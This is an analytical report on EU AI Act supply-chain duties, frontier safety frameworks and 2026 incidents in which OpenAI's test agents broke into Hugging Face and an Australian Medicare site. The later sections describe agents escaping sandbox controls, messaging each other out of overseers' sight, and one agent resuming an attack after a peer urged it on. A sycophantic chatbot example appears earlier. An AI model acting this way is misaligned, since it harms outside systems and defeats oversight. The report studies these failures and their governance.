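In the European Union, the law gives companies duties to one another beyond those in their contracts. The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models and for AI systems, the finished products. The company that puts either one on the market is its provider. When one company builds another's model into a product, the model's provider keeps the duties for the model and the downstream company takes on those for the product, as PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* explains.

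Article 53 of the EU AI Act obliges a model's provider to keep one set of documents for regulators, who can ask to see it, and another for companies that want to build on the model. In its guidelines on general-purpose models, the European Commission (2025) explains that these companies need the second set to understand the model and meet their own obligations. The documents for regulators must include the results of the provider's tests. The documents for companies must explain what the model can and can't do, but the minimum contents lawmakers adopted in 2024 don't include test results. A start-up might therefore learn that the model sometimes gets medical questions wrong without learning how often.

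Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that fine-tunes a model becomes the provider of the modified version only if the change makes a significant difference to the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rule of thumb, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27*, a change is significant if it takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If the company can't find out or estimate that figure, the threshold is a third of 10^25 operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for one without. CMS's *General-purpose AI models* adds that the new provider's duties cover only its modification. The guidelines are not legally binding, but SCAI's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* notes that they will guide enforcement. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties, including with fines, since 2 August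 2026.

For products, the rules on changing providers apply to high-risk systems, including some used in hiring and medical care. Under *Article 25*, which the Commission's AI Act Service Desk publishes with the 2026 amendments, another company becomes the provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or gives an ordinary system a new purpose that makes it high-risk. The original provider must then supply technical documentation, explain known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing, unless it has clearly stated that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one.

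Article 25 also covers companies that supply a model for someone else's high-risk system. The supplier and the system's provider must agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply. These rules don't apply yet. In June 2026, CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* reported that lawmakers had pushed the high-risk rules back to late 2027 or 2028. At that time, the Commission was still preparing its guidelines on value-chain responsibilities and on what counts as a substantial modification of a system.

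### A health chatbot in a clinic

Suppose a start-up with 15 employees pays a large developer for access to its best model. The start-up fine-tunes the model on medical conversations, writes instructions for it and sells the result as a chatbot that answers questions about symptoms and test results. A clinic with eight doctors puts the chatbot on its website.

The fine-tuning is very unlikely to make the start-up the provider of a new model. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter (the numbers in the model that training adjusts) for each token of text. With 100 million tokens and 100 billion parameters, that comes to 6 × 10^19 operations. If the model has systemic risk, even the fallback threshold is more than 50,000 times higher. That result seems sensible for an ordinary medical fine-tune. But BSR points out that downstream companies can easily undo a model's safeguards, and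 a small fine-tune that did so would also fall far below the threshold. In that case, regulators would have to rely on the broader test of significant change.

The start-up is still the provider of the chatbot as a product. But if the chatbot counts as high-risk and the clinic offers it under the clinic's name, Article 25 makes the clinic the provider, even though the clinic knows the least about how the chatbot works. The two can assign the duties differently by contract, and the clinic would be wise to insist on that.

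| | What it can test | What it can learn only from the others |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The model's medical knowledge, its safeguards and the effects of its training | The start-up's instructions, the clinic's procedures and what happened to patients |
| Start-up | The finished chatbot, using invented patients | The model's training data, its known failures and the developer's plans to change it |
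| Clinic | The chatbot's answers to its own patients, against its own procedures | How the model and filters work, and what went wrong at other clinics |

A first example is a chatbot that treats chest pain as less urgent when the patient is a woman. According to BSR, this bias could come from old medical data that underestimate women's pain. The data supplier could have corrected the data, and the developer could have tested the model for the bias. The start-up could also find it with little work by writing 100 descriptions of chest pain and submitting each one twice, once for a man and once for a woman. If the bias affects 3% of these pairs, the test has a 95% chance of showing it at least once. The clinic may see only a few patients with chest pain a month, and never two who differ only in sex.

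Suppose a patient spends an hour arguing that she no longer needs her blood pressure tablets, and the chatbot eventually agrees. Researchers call this sycophancy. BSR links it to training in which people rate a model's answers and may prefer the ones that flatter them. The start-up could discover the problem in long test conversations and add an instruction to the chatbot, but only the developer can change the original training. The developer should have tested for sycophancy, because other users argue with chatbots too.

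The developer may also replace the model with a version that is better at most tasks but less likely to tell people to see a doctor. The start-up's old test results would no longer apply, and it may not know that the model has changed. With two weeks' notice and early access, the start-up could rerun its tests before patients used the new version. Most of the blame would be the developer's if it gave no warning, but the start-up would be at fault if it ignored one.

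Finally, the clinic closes its evening phone line, but the chatbot keeps telling patients to call it. At nine o'clock a man with chest pain calls and nobody answers. Neither the developer nor the start-up could have caught this by testing, because the advice was correct until the clinic changed its hours. The clinic should have updated the chatbot or told the start-up. In a less serious case that BSR mentions, a tribunal held Air Canada liable after the airline's chatbot gave a customer wrong information about a discount.

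### How much the model's developer should carry

These failures offer some support for the view that model developers should carry more of the burden of assessment. The developer knew the most about the sycophancy and the new version and could do the most about them. Sharing the work also saves money. If a thorough test of medical knowledge costs $200,000, a thousand start-ups that each run it on the same model will spend $200 million to learn roughly the same thing.

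Developers reply that they can't foresee every use. Allison-Hope, Kelley and colleagues (2025) observe in *Ten Insights From Other Domains That Inform Responsible AI Frameworks* that a developer knows more about how a system was trained, while a deployer knows more about its inputs and outputs. Several of them work for Google, which would benefit from a narrower duty on developers, but the closed phone line supports their point. BSR adds that safeguards for one use can interfere with another. A children's learning app should never produce the words "I will kill you", but a novelist may need them, so a developer can't simply train the model never to write them.

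This is a good argument against making developers guarantee every product, but it gives little reason to exempt them from testing for common uses. A developer can expect questions about chest pain without knowing about a particular clinic. It can also ask new customers what they are building and collect reports of what goes wrong.

Those reports could be more useful than any test before release. If a dangerous answer appears once in 10,000 conversations, a clinic with 500 conversations a month will see one about every 20 months and may take it for a fluke. A developer whose model serves 1,000 such clinics could hear of 50 cases a month, but only if the clinics and start-ups pass them on. *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* (Brown, 2023), a paper for Britain's Ada Lovelace Institute, recommends that regulators require channels for passing critical information along the chain, so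 that deployers learn how a system was made and suppliers hear about the problems they are best placed to fix.

The power to cut off access is of limited use. To find violations at the clinic, the developer might have to read patients' messages. If it closes the account, the clinic's patients lose the chatbot, and the start-up may move to a less demanding supplier. Some developers also compete with their customers and could use safety as an excuse to remove a rival. The Center for American Progress points to similar worries about competition in Apple's App Store, where Apple must approve each app. Filters that are on by default avoid many of these problems because they protect patients before anyone has found a violation.

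The developer should therefore test for common uses, disclose known failures, warn customers before it changes the model and act on the reports it receives. The start-up should test the finished chatbot, and the clinic should check it against its own procedures. If the law made the developer responsible for all the assessment, more clinics might make the mistake that BSR warns about and skip their own checks. The start-up is in the most difficult position because it needs information from the developer that it has little power to demand. Article 25 will require a written agreement if the chatbot is high-risk, but a company with 15 employees will have little influence over the terms when it negotiates with one of the largest developers. The EU's AI Office may publish model contract terms, but the developer could decline to use them.

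## The companies' own safety frameworks

A start-up that can't get test results from its supplier can at least read the supplier's safety framework. Anthropic issued its first framework in September 2023. OpenAI and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, adopted similar policies within a few months, according to Anthropic (2026). The companies revise them often. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) had reached version 3.1 by April, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July. Laws in California, New York and the EU now require some developers to have such a framework.

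Most frameworks consist of if-then rules. If a model can do a certain dangerous thing, the company must have certain safeguards before it releases the model or, in some cases, before it continues training. A company that writes the rule early chooses its limit before anyone knows which product the limit will delay. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes the same order in established safety standards, where an organisation decides how much risk is acceptable before it analyses particular risks.

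### One clause in use

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. It deals only with severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. The ransom attacks in the earlier example, at $100 million a year, would be far too small to count. OpenAI handles lesser harms separately.

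Each risk area in OpenAI's framework has two thresholds, High and Critical. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help. It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a goal. A High model needs safeguards against misuse before OpenAI releases it, and a Critical model also needs them during development. When OpenAI wrote the framework, it had not worked out which safeguards would be enough for a Critical model, so under its rules it must halt further development until it has.

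OpenAI's staff test the model and consult experts. The Safety Advisory Group, a group of senior employees, then recommends safeguards. The company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision.

In August 2026 a model called Astra, then still in development, triggered this clause. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that the company had concluded the night before, after several days of test results, that it could not rule out Critical capability. OpenAI moved testing into isolated environments, restricted Astra's access to networks and tools, strengthened protection against theft of the model, and set up monitors to read its written reasoning and alert security staff to risky actions. Internal work with Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements had to stop, and OpenAI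 said it would ask government agencies to test the model.

The framework had some effect, since a test result changed how staff worked within days and the public heard about it before release. But the clause calls for a halt to further development, and OpenAI paused only some of the work. Perhaps "cannot rule out" does not count as crossing the threshold, so the clause did not yet apply. Or perhaps OpenAI regarded the new controls as the missing Critical standard. The announcement fits both readings, so outsiders cannot tell whether the company followed its own rule.

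The threshold also leaves room for judgement. If a model broke into six of twenty well-defended test systems, OpenAI would have to decide whether six counted as "many".

### Compared with what?

A model's marginal risk is the harm it adds beyond what people could already do without it. For example, a chatbot that repeats a chemistry textbook adds very little. The idea is sensible, but the estimate depends heavily on what people are assumed to have without the model.

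In the ransom example, the model raised the success rate of 1,000 attempted break-ins from 1% to 3%, which put it well over the company's limit of $20 million a year. Suppose a rival has already released a model that raises the success rate to 2.8%. Compared with that rate, the company's model adds only two successful attacks, or $10 million. The same model, with the same test results, now passes without any safeguards.

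OpenAI's threshold for biological weapons uses a fixed baseline, the tools available in 2021. For new kinds of biological or chemical weapon, Anthropic gives the best AI models of 2023 as an example of a baseline. A rival's release doesn't change either baseline, but both companies can take competitors into account at a later stage. The news article *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025) reported that OpenAI reserved the right to change its requirements if another company released a high-risk system without comparable protections. Anthropic can justify going ahead partly by arguing that its own systems add little to the risk other companies' systems already pose. If it does this, it must publish a comparison with its competitors and explain the benefits of continuing. Its board and the trust that elects most of the directors must also approve the risk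 report, which otherwise needs approval only from the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy.

Comparing a model with its rivals is right for a single decision, because holding the model back would prevent only two attacks, while all its customers would lose its benefits. But if every company reasons this way, the risks add up. Ten releases that each raise the success rate by 0.2 percentage points would take it from 1% to 3%. Each would add $10 million and pass, but together they would add $100 million, five times the limit. If each were compared with the original 1% instead, the third release would fail. Two companies with equally dangerous models could even use each other's as the baseline and both report a marginal risk of zero. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, found several companies measuring risk against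 competitors and warned that standards could weaken across the industry as a result.

### Grading the frameworks

That warning comes from a study of twelve companies' frameworks that a team at the research group SaferAI released in December 2025. The team scored each framework on 65 weighted criteria, covering how the company identifies, analyses and reduces risks and assigns responsibility for them. The criteria come from a proposal by Campos and others that adapts practices from aviation, nuclear power and banking to AI. A company following the proposal would state the most risk it would accept, as a probability and a severity. It would then work out the level of protection each test result required, and stop if it could not reach that level. Siméon Campos, who helped write the proposal, also worked on the study that graded the companies against it.

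Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere, a Canadian developer, scored lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. Stelling and colleagues also calculated the score a company would get if it adopted the best practice among the twelve companies on each criterion. This figure varies between versions of the paper, and is 51% in the third.

A company that copied its peers' best practices would score 75% on governance, where the median is 20%, but only 28% on risk analysis, where the median is 17%. One explanation the team offers is that companies can borrow governance practices from older industries, but may still have to invent some methods for analysing AI risk. That makes the low governance scores harder to excuse, because companies could appoint a risk officer, for example, without any new research. Seven of the twelve frameworks scored zero on internal audit, and only Anthropic's described anything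 like an executive risk officer.

All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Most also did not make clear who could veto a release, and used phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing development. Nobody can show that a company broke a promise to consider something, so a law that lets regulators fine a company for violating its own framework gives the company a reason to keep such phrases.

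A low grade shows that a company has committed itself to little in writing, not that it is careless. A company could test thoroughly but publish two vague pages, or publish a detailed policy and ignore it. The team acknowledges this. It also concedes that scoring involves judgement and that it checked whether commitments were present, not how good they were. The paper gives quotations and reasons for all 780 scores, so readers can dispute each judgement. Anthropic's 34% does not mean that it is a third as safe as an airline or a nuclear plant, because nobody has scored either by the same criteria.

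Grades also go out of date. Anthropic rewrote the framework with the highest score about two months after the study came out.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) restated the company's 2023 promise not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safety and security measures kept the risk below acceptable levels. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, this meant that Anthropic would pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next danger level. On 24 February 2026, the company replaced that promise with one that depends on what its competitors do.

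Anthropic said its tests were less conclusive than it had hoped. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them did not prove that the risk was high. It supported a longer laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Governments had also moved slowly. A single company might be unable to build the safeguards that more capable models needed. Anthropic cited a report from RAND, an American research organisation, which found that RAND's highest standard for protecting a model from theft was not currently achievable and would probably require help from national security agencies.

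Anthropic's main argument was that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. One executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Anthropic acknowledges that the situation it fears had not yet arisen.

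This argument works best for harms that any leading model could cause. A criminal whom Anthropic turns away can go to a less careful company, so a pause at Anthropic alone might prevent little. The argument is weaker for dangers that come from Anthropic's own systems. If thieves might steal its newest model, or the model might sabotage the company's research, not building it removes that danger whatever other companies do. Anthropic could reply that it would still fall behind and lose influence over the industry, and it may be right, but a company that simply wanted to keep selling would give the same reply.

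The July version still contains two promises to delay, both only for what Anthropic calls highly capable models. These are models that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or that have probably helped to double the pace of AI progress. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model is managing catastrophic risk well, it will delay until it matches them. Anthropic itself judges whether either condition holds. A model that could help a student make a known biological weapon, but could not automate AI research, would trigger neither promise. For that danger, Anthropic commits to keeping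 its existing protections, such as filters that block weapons-related requests, and it can still pause whenever it chooses.

In return, the company now promises to disclose more through a risk report every three to six months, including an explanation of why it thinks the benefits of its models justify their risks. It must also obtain an outside review if a report covers a highly capable model and leaves out information that a reader would need to judge the conclusions.

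### Can a company bind itself?

*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments. "Broke" seems too strong, since the company changed the policy openly and before any model had forced it to pause, but that doesn't help anyone who relied on the old promise. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group, has a different complaint. In the institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, she argues that Anthropic's policies had always focused too much on future catastrophes and too little on harm from present-day chatbots, an objection that keeping the old promise would not have met.

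The dispute resumed on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, organised *The MisAnthropic Statement*, whose signatories declare that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". They accuse it of warning about AI that improves itself while racing to build it first, of quietly weakening its safety pledges, and of lobbying for regulation that serves its own interests. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #86*, an issue of the Center's newsletter, that the statement had more than 1,000 signatories within a week. Constantin (2026) notes in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that they included safety researchers and accelerationists, who want AI built as fast as possible.

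The charge that Anthropic weakened its pledge to pause is fair. The claim that it did so quietly is harder to defend, because the company published the new policy with a long explanation. The range of signatories shows how widely people distrust Anthropic, but the pause campaigners and accelerationists among them would be unlikely to agree on what it should have done instead.

Before the listing, Anthropic had answered a similar accusation from a departing researcher, who said it was gambling with people's lives. A spokesperson replied that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry", according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. The company also pointed to its testing and its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. Being among the strongest in the industry doesn't show that the safeguards are strong enough. In June 2026, the Center for AI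 Safety's *AISN #75* reported that Anthropic had also called for an option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development across the industry.

Anthropic credits the old promise with pushing its staff to develop better filters against chemical and biological weapons, which it put into use in May 2025 at what it considers a reasonable cost. It gave up the promise before reaching the levels at which it expected compliance to become extremely hard. A commitment that lasts only while compliance is manageable has some value, but outsiders most need it to hold when compliance is difficult.

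Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the officer in charge propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. The trust cannot veto a weaker policy, although it can replace most of the directors afterwards. Anthropic could have made its promise harder to withdraw by requiring the trust's consent or by signing a contract that let an outsider claim a penalty, though a board that feared losing to competitors would have been reluctant to agree to either. Anthropic now writes that the best solution is probably for third parties to decide which developers must make a case for safety and whether that case is good enough.

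### A common floor

Anthropic's remaining promises depend on what its competitors do, which is hard to judge while each company measures danger in its own way. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Matthew Ball and colleagues, July 2026) proposed translating the companies' thresholds into shared minimum levels that an outsider could check. Any company could still set a stricter limit.

The companies' frameworks differ widely on cyberattacks. Google DeepMind's threshold depends on how much extra harm a model would be expected to cause, while OpenAI's depend on what the model can do. Anterola and colleagues think Google DeepMind's threshold and OpenAI's High threshold describe roughly the same danger. Neither Google DeepMind nor Anthropic has an equivalent of OpenAI's Critical threshold. Anthropic put off setting a cyber threshold in 2025 and dropped the category in February 2026, and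 its July policy doesn't restore it. A model like Astra could therefore trigger a halt under one company's framework and nothing under another's, although Anthropic still tests for cyber capabilities.

The proposal converts all of this into expected harm per year. For each type of attack, an assessor multiplies the number of attempts by the chance of success and the harm per success, once with AI and once without, and subtracts:

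Added harm = (attempts × success rate × harm per success, with AI) − (the same, without AI)

The $100 million in the ransom example comes from this calculation. The assessor then adds up the results for all types of attack. Because the comparison is with a world without AI, no company can reduce its figure by pointing to a rival's model.

The success rate is the product of the chances of completing each stage of an attack. If a gang has a 50% chance of getting into a network, a 30% chance of then reaching the important machines and a 20% chance of then locking them, it succeeds 3% of the time (0.5 × 0.3 × 0.2). A model that doubled the chance at any one stage would double the overall success rate. Tests on practice networks can help estimate these chances, and Anterola and colleagues draw on a test that simulates a 32-step attack on a company.

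Finally, the assessor multiplies the result by a number for how widely the model is available. Ordinary access over the internet counts as 1, access for vetted customers as less than 1, and an open-weight release can count as more than 1. If vetting cut exposure to a tenth, the model in the example would add $10 million. If an open-weight release doubled exposure, it would add $200 million. Two companies with identical models could then have to adopt different safeguards, and everyone could see why.

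Most of the inputs are still guesses. Anterola and colleagues call their own values illustrative, and the evidence is weakest for the availability multiplier. Even their starting estimate, that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, has a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. A model that increased the total by 1% might therefore add anything from $1 billion to $10 billion. An auditor could confirm that a company had followed the procedure and still have little idea whether the estimate was right.

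For biological weapons, they conclude that the evidence is too weak to support any number, and use the method to identify what is missing. They get further with AI that automates AI research, where they ask whether progress has departed from its past trend instead of estimating expected harm. Anthropic and OpenAI already use the pace of progress in their thresholds, but set it differently. One of Anthropic's tests is whether the pace has doubled. OpenAI's Critical threshold includes achieving a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. If AI tripled the pace, Anthropic might have to treat its threshold as crossed, while OpenAI's speed test would remain unmet.

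A shared measure would make such differences visible and give Anthropic better evidence about whether its competitors are managing their risks well. Anterola and colleagues accept that enforcing a floor would require an oversight body with the power to audit and penalise companies. Until one exists, a company that finds the floor too burdensome can drop it, as Anthropic dropped its promise to pause.

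## OpenAI's agent incidents of 2026 and California's lawsuit

Safety frameworks mostly concern what a company must do before it releases a model. But in June and July 2026, models that OpenAI was running internally broke into the systems of another company and of the Australian government, and OpenAI took weeks to notice.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs an online platform where developers share AI models and data. The models that broke into it were working as agents, meaning OpenAI had connected them to tools and let them take many steps without human direction. OpenAI's staff were testing how well the models could hack, and ran them in sandboxes, isolated computer environments that should have kept them off the internet. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release.

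The test had 898 tasks, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). In each one, a model had to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer. The test included 198 tasks that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved, but the agents rarely gave up on them. The agents got around the controls on internet access, left messages for one another on an internal service, and began searching other companies' systems for answers. These 198 tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed in their messages.

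Many of the agents had found their answers days earlier. They kept going because they had read about the test online and concluded that the grading software would also check how they had found the answer. OpenAI's version of the software didn't check this, so the break-in didn't improve their scores.

Some agents noted in their written reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was probably unauthorised, and a few refused to take part. One agent paused for this reason, then carried on when another posted a message telling it to go ahead. Testing a single agent could not have revealed this weakness.

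California later said in its complaint that about 700 agents took part, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face's analysis found more than 17,600 hacking actions between 9 and 13 July, according to the Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack*. The agents accessed five customer datasets, and Hugging Face said they affected no other models, datasets or applications that customers use. The agents could have done much more damage, because they had gained administrator-level control over parts of Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI deserves little credit for the limited damage, since its security staff did not yet know about the attack.

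### Eight weeks of missed signs

In late May, a team at OpenAI saw an agent leaving messages and reaching the internet. On 4 July, the agents' activity knocked out the internal service they were using. The security team opened an incident the next day, closed one of the agents' routes, rebuilt the service and let the tests resume. The people leading that response did not know that the agents had been using the service to communicate. By 8 July, the agents were again reaching the internet and exchanging messages.

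Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had suffered an intrusion. OpenAI says that its own monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, that its investigators linked it to Hugging Face on 20 July, and that it told Hugging Face and the public on 21 July. This disclosure came about eight weeks after the first sighting.

OpenAI had a reason to run the tests with fewer safeguards than its public products have. If a model refuses to hack, the tester learns little about whether it can. But this doesn't explain why nobody was monitoring the tests. OpenAI already had software that reads a model's written reasoning and flags misbehaviour, and used it on many training runs and most of its internal coding work, but not on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is probably somewhat generous,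 because OpenAI improved the software after studying this incident. Even so, monitoring would have taken little effort and wouldn't have interfered with the test.

OpenAI now requires such monitoring whenever it trains or tests its more capable models with tools. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The company also paused some training, and its largest planned run of one type of training was still on hold in late August.

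The public had to wait for most of these details. Fortune (2026) reported that within days of the disclosure, executives at other AI companies were demanding an explanation, and OpenAI promised a technical report without giving a date. A week after the disclosure, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) contrasted the two companies' accounts. OpenAI published its full report on 26 August. METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that study the risks of advanced AI, published their own investigation of the models' behaviour the same day.

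Further incidents came out piecemeal. OpenAI said its models had also used four accounts on four other public services, two of them only to read information, according to eSecurity Planet's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show*. It described none of these as being as serious as the attack on Hugging Face. On 5 September it confirmed that its agents had used wiki sites, which anyone can edit, as message boards. The confirmation followed a Reuters report that a swarm of agents had taken over a German site earlier in the year, according to the agency's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026). OpenAI then promised a framework for reporting such cases, according to MLex's *OpenAI reworks framework to report AI-breakout cyberattacks* (2026).

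OpenAI isn't the only developer with this problem, since Anthropic's prospectus disclosed similar incidents during security testing.

### Ninety-seven days in Australia

In June an OpenAI agent got into non-public parts of a website for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, provides the site for anyone to look up statistics on medical spending. Nobody had asked the agent to hack anything. Its task was to research medical spending, and it turned to the Medicare site after failing to get non-public data from another Australian health body.

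The dates come from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released through parliament on 23 November, at a senator's request. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) arranges them into a timeline.

| Date in Australia | Event | Days since the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June (18 June in California) | The agent gets into the Medicare site | 0 |
| 12 August at the latest | OpenAI's security team records the incident internally | 54 |
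| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff find the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness in its site | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and national cybersecurity officials have been told | 92 |
| 24 September | The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, tells the public | 97 |

OpenAI found the incident while looking back through billions of training and test runs, which helps to explain the first 54 days. The next 29 are harder to defend, because by then the company had a written record of the incident and could have warned Services Australia while it worked out the details.

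OpenAI eventually emailed an address where the public can report security flaws. It described a "security vulnerability" and offered a briefing and supporting evidence. The company reported that the model had read parts of internal program files and created a small test file on the server, and said it had found no evidence of access to patient records. These details were useful to the agency's technicians, but a company that knows its model broke into a government system should probably also phone a senior official.

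The government then added its own delays. Nobody read the email for almost 36 hours, until a daily check of the inbox. Staff began testing the claim after the weekend, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute. Officials also worried that OpenAI might announce the breach before they were ready. Of the 97 days between the break-in and the announcement, 83 passed before OpenAI's email and 14 after it. The government's own security systems apparently did not flag the break-in during those 83 days.

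In the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026), Albanese said that the agent had accessed public and non-public files, but that officials did not believe it had reached personal information. Investigators were still trying to find out what other government systems it had affected. Albanese also said that the agent had written files to an internal server. Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026) noted that OpenAI's published account did not confirm this. OpenAI's email to the agency confirmed part of it by mentioning a small test file.

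*Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* (Kobie, 2026) describes Australian officials as furious about the delay. *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* (White) reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to members of parliament in early October. The government has set up a taskforce and plans to introduce an AI safety law in 2027.

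### From investigation to lawsuit in California

When OpenAI changed its corporate structure in October 2025, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said his office had secured concessions to ensure that "safety will be prioritized" (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan*, 2025). In September 2026 he announced a formal investigation into the Hugging Face incident. On 30 September he served OpenAI with a subpoena for information (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He sued the company in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November.

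California Attorney General Rob Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names two defendants, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation and the business it oversees, OpenAI Group. Bonta relies on two general laws that long predate modern AI, although California also has a newer law with its own rule on reporting AI incidents. The Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Public nuisance law covers conduct that interferes with rights shared by a whole community or a large number of people.

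Under the first law, Bonta argues that OpenAI misled customers and the public. He says the company assured them that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, while it removed protections and broke its own internal policies. A court can test this claim by comparing the company's statements with its records. OpenAI has admitted that its monitoring software was not running on the tests behind the Hugging Face attack, so the claim may depend largely on what the company had promised about internal tests.

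The nuisance claim is more ambitious. Bonta argues that OpenAI's testing endangers anyone whose computer is connected to the internet, and that outsiders shouldn't have to pay to protect themselves from it. To win, he will probably have to persuade the court that the danger continues despite the changes OpenAI made after July.

The two sides agree on more of the facts than the language of the lawsuit suggests.

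| Issue | What OpenAI accepts | What California alleges |
|---|---|---|
| Early signs | Staff saw unauthorised internet access in late May, and some signals should have led to an earlier response | OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped |
| Safeguards | It did not extend all its usual protections to these tests | It knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment |
| Discovery | Its own alarm on 19 July led it to the attack | By OpenAI's own account, it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face informed it |
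| Cause | Faults in training, missing safeguards and poor escalation of warnings | A culture that put growth and speed ahead of safety |
| The investigation | It says it has engaged constructively with the state | It refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about |

The two sides may disagree about discovery partly because they use the word differently. Hugging Face's public notice came three days before OpenAI's alarm. IT Pro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that people familiar with the matter told Reuters in July that OpenAI did not know about the attack until it was over. OpenAI's internal records should show whether the alarm or the notice led its staff to the attack.

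Bonta also says that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. Investigators need details of each case to judge how serious the incidents were, since an agent that leaves a note on a wiki and a swarm that takes over servers might each count as one incident. Bonta alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.

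He made all these allegations "based on information and belief", a legal phrase for claims that the state believes but has not yet proved. The case is still in its first weeks. On 22 November Bonta explained in his newsletter why he had sued, according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

### What the state wants, and OpenAI's reply

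Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices and remove the danger to the public. He also wants OpenAI to return any money it obtained improperly, give up any profits from the alleged violations and pay civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation for each defendant.

The size of the penalties depends on what the court counts as a violation. If it counted 80 losses of control once for each defendant, the total would be $400,000 (80 × 2 × $2,500), or about five minutes of OpenAI's third-quarter revenue. If it counted a million customers whom OpenAI had misled, the total could reach $5 billion. A court order might matter more than either sum. If a judge required OpenAI to monitor every test of a capable model, the company could not drop that duty by revising its safety framework.

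OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI company has identified. He also pointed to the technical and independent reports, the stronger safeguards and a new framework for identifying when agents depart from instructions (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

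Some evidence supports the claim that the problem is widespread. METR has told Congress that many leading developers rely mainly on other AI systems to watch the models they are testing, or on written instructions to restrain them, according to *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026). But weak precautions across the industry wouldn't make OpenAI's adequate. Pusateri's point is a better argument about the remedy, because an order against OpenAI would leave its competitors free to test as before, and only a general rule could bind them all. A federal bill that OpenAI and Anthropic support has not passed, according to *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026).

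### Assessing the test as well as the model

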